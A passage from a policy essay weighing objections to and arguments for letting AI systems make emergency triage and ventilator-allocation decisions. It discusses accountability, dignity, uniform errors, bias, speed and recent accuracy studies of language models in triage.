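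The most common objection concerns accountability. Michael Massey, a resident physician quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, from the AFT, a union that represents nurses as well as teachers, said of the Cicero bill, "It doesn't seem like there would be any accountability." His objection is too strong if he meant legal liability, since the bill requires malpractice insurance and a bond of at least $50,000, and lets patients sue. Nonalgorithmic makes the better point that the bill would license a company, whereas a physician's licence binds a person whom others can question and discipline. The bill requires each company to name a physician as medical director, but the title alone would not make that physician liable for what the AI does.

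Compensation would not tell Boyd's family why he went without, and New York's officer could not tell them much either. Accountability is therefore a reason to require that a named person can explain and answer for each refusal, whether the rule is on paper or in software. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA's liability brief of October 2026 assigns responsibility by each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, most of the blame for a bad SOFA ranking would belong to the people who adopted the rule.

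According to the argument from dignity, letting a machine refuse someone care would wrong that person however accurate the machine was, and even if it were fully insured. The European Left objects that a machine does not understand fear, surrender or the value of a human life. Vicky Byrd, who leads the Montana Nurses Association, told the AFT that patients have a right to care from people who know them and listen to them.

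It's doubtful how much of this carries over from weapons to triage. A soldier can decide not to fire and nobody dies, but in triage someone goes without the ventilator whoever decides. A lottery involves no understanding of fear, yet many people think it is the most respectful way to choose between patients with equal claims. People seem to feel insulted when they are judged by something that cannot understand what it is judging. That objection would apply to a language model that compared the worth of Ames and Boyd, but much less to a computer that applied a published rule to both. It also applies to an officer who never meets either of them.

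Another objection is that software repeats its mistakes. If 200 triage officers each misjudge 5% of their patients in different ways, the errors are spread across all sorts of people. If one program misjudges 5% of all patients, the total is the same, but every mistake may fall on people with chronic kidney disease. The old kidney equation did something like this to Black patients. The usual reply is that a uniform error is easier to find and correct, and the transplant network did eventually correct that one. But the equation had been in use for years by then, and in a pandemic the patients would die before anyone finished the analysis. Again, a statewide paper chart would repeat its errors in the same way.

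Unforeseen cases are the best argument for keeping a person involved. The AFT stresses that clinicians notice subtle changes and recognise trouble that the numbers don't show. But a language model that read the whole record could find the note that Boyd's creatinine has been 2.6 for years, a fact that New York's chart has no place for. The newest software may therefore handle unexpected facts better than the protocols that a model ban would preserve. It still could not use a fact that nobody wrote down, and no one has shown that it would weigh unusual facts correctly.

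### The arguments against

Consistency counts in favour of machines, because Boyd's chances should not depend on which officer is on duty, but a machine can also apply a bad rule consistently. The teams in Washington State's simulations often put the same patient in different bands. A fixed formula never does that, but a language model can, because small changes in how someone describes a patient can change its answer.

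Human judgment may also be biased, and a doctor's signature does not remove the bias. Some of the American doctors who quietly withheld ventilators in 2020 were relying on early death rates that turned out to be too high, and nobody reviewed their choices. Fight for the Future replies that models learn bias from their data and make existing disparities worse, which can also be true. The advantage of software is that researchers can measure its bias if the maker lets them, as Miller and colleagues could with SOFA, but they cannot test reasons a doctor keeps private.

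The need for speed justifies letting a defibrillator decide, and it might justify letting an algorithm decide for one medic with forty casualties. It is a much weaker reason to let software allocate ventilators, because human teams can already sort patients quickly, and Ames and Boyd can both stay on their masks for a while. The European Left treats speed as a danger, because military systems already recommend actions faster than people can check them. A hospital that used software to process more patients per triage officer would have the same problem.

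The Cicero Institute also argues that in a town without a doctor, the alternative to AI triage may be no triage. The AFT answers that AI triage would give hospitals one more reason not to hire staff. This dispute is about routine care and has little bearing on an intensive care unit with one ventilator, because the unit must already have skilled staff to run the ventilator.

Accuracy has the most new evidence, and that evidence is mixed. A 2026 study in *Science* tested OpenAI's o1 language model on the written records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. When patients had just arrived, the model named the right diagnosis or something very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 50% and 55% for two doctors, according to The Conversation's *AI in the Emergency Department* (2026). o1 dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

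The study measured how accurately the AI and doctors diagnosed patients at triage, not how well they decided who should be seen first, so headlines about AI beating doctors at triage overstate its findings. A doctor who mistakes a clot in the lung for a heart attack has the diagnosis wrong but would still send the patient straight in. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the study included two doctors and 76 patients. According to The Conversation, the model never saw how breathless or frightened anyone looked. That is a serious limit if the alternative is an emergency nurse, but New York's triage officer doesn't see the patient either.

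The other study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026), tested advice to the public. It gave OpenAI's consumer health chatbot 60 scenarios written by doctors, each in 16 versions. The chatbot handled textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions well, but in 52% of its responses to true emergencies it advised less urgent care than the doctors' standard required. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within a day or two. When a scenario included relatives who played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards waiting.

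A person at home might have answered follow-up questions and got better advice. The study also had no comparison group of nurses or doctors, so it shows that the chatbot was unsafe on these cases but not that people would have done better. The study is still more relevant to triage than the *Science* result because it scored urgency. The results may differ partly because the model in Boston read notes by clinicians who had already asked the right questions, whereas the chatbot had to work from a patient's account. A system that does well with a chart may do badly when it has to question the patient itself.

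Neither study involved rationing, and no study has compared a modern model with SOFA in choosing who gets a ventilator. Suppose 200 patients need 100 ventilators, half of them would survive with one, and none would survive without. A score no better than chance would save about 50. If a trained model chose 100 patients of whom 60 would live, it would save 10 more, so a ban on such models would lead to 10 more deaths. SOFA performed close to chance among the patients around St. Louis, so there is room for improvement, although some of those deaths may be unpredictable.

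Hospitals would still have to decide how to use a better prediction. They could let a trained model estimate each patient's chance of survival while a committee kept control of the bands, the lottery and the rules on chronic illness. The values ban would allow this arrangement, but the model ban would forbid it. Boyd would benefit if the model's estimate reflected that his kidneys were no worse than usual, though the officer would still need the authority to act on anything the estimate left out.
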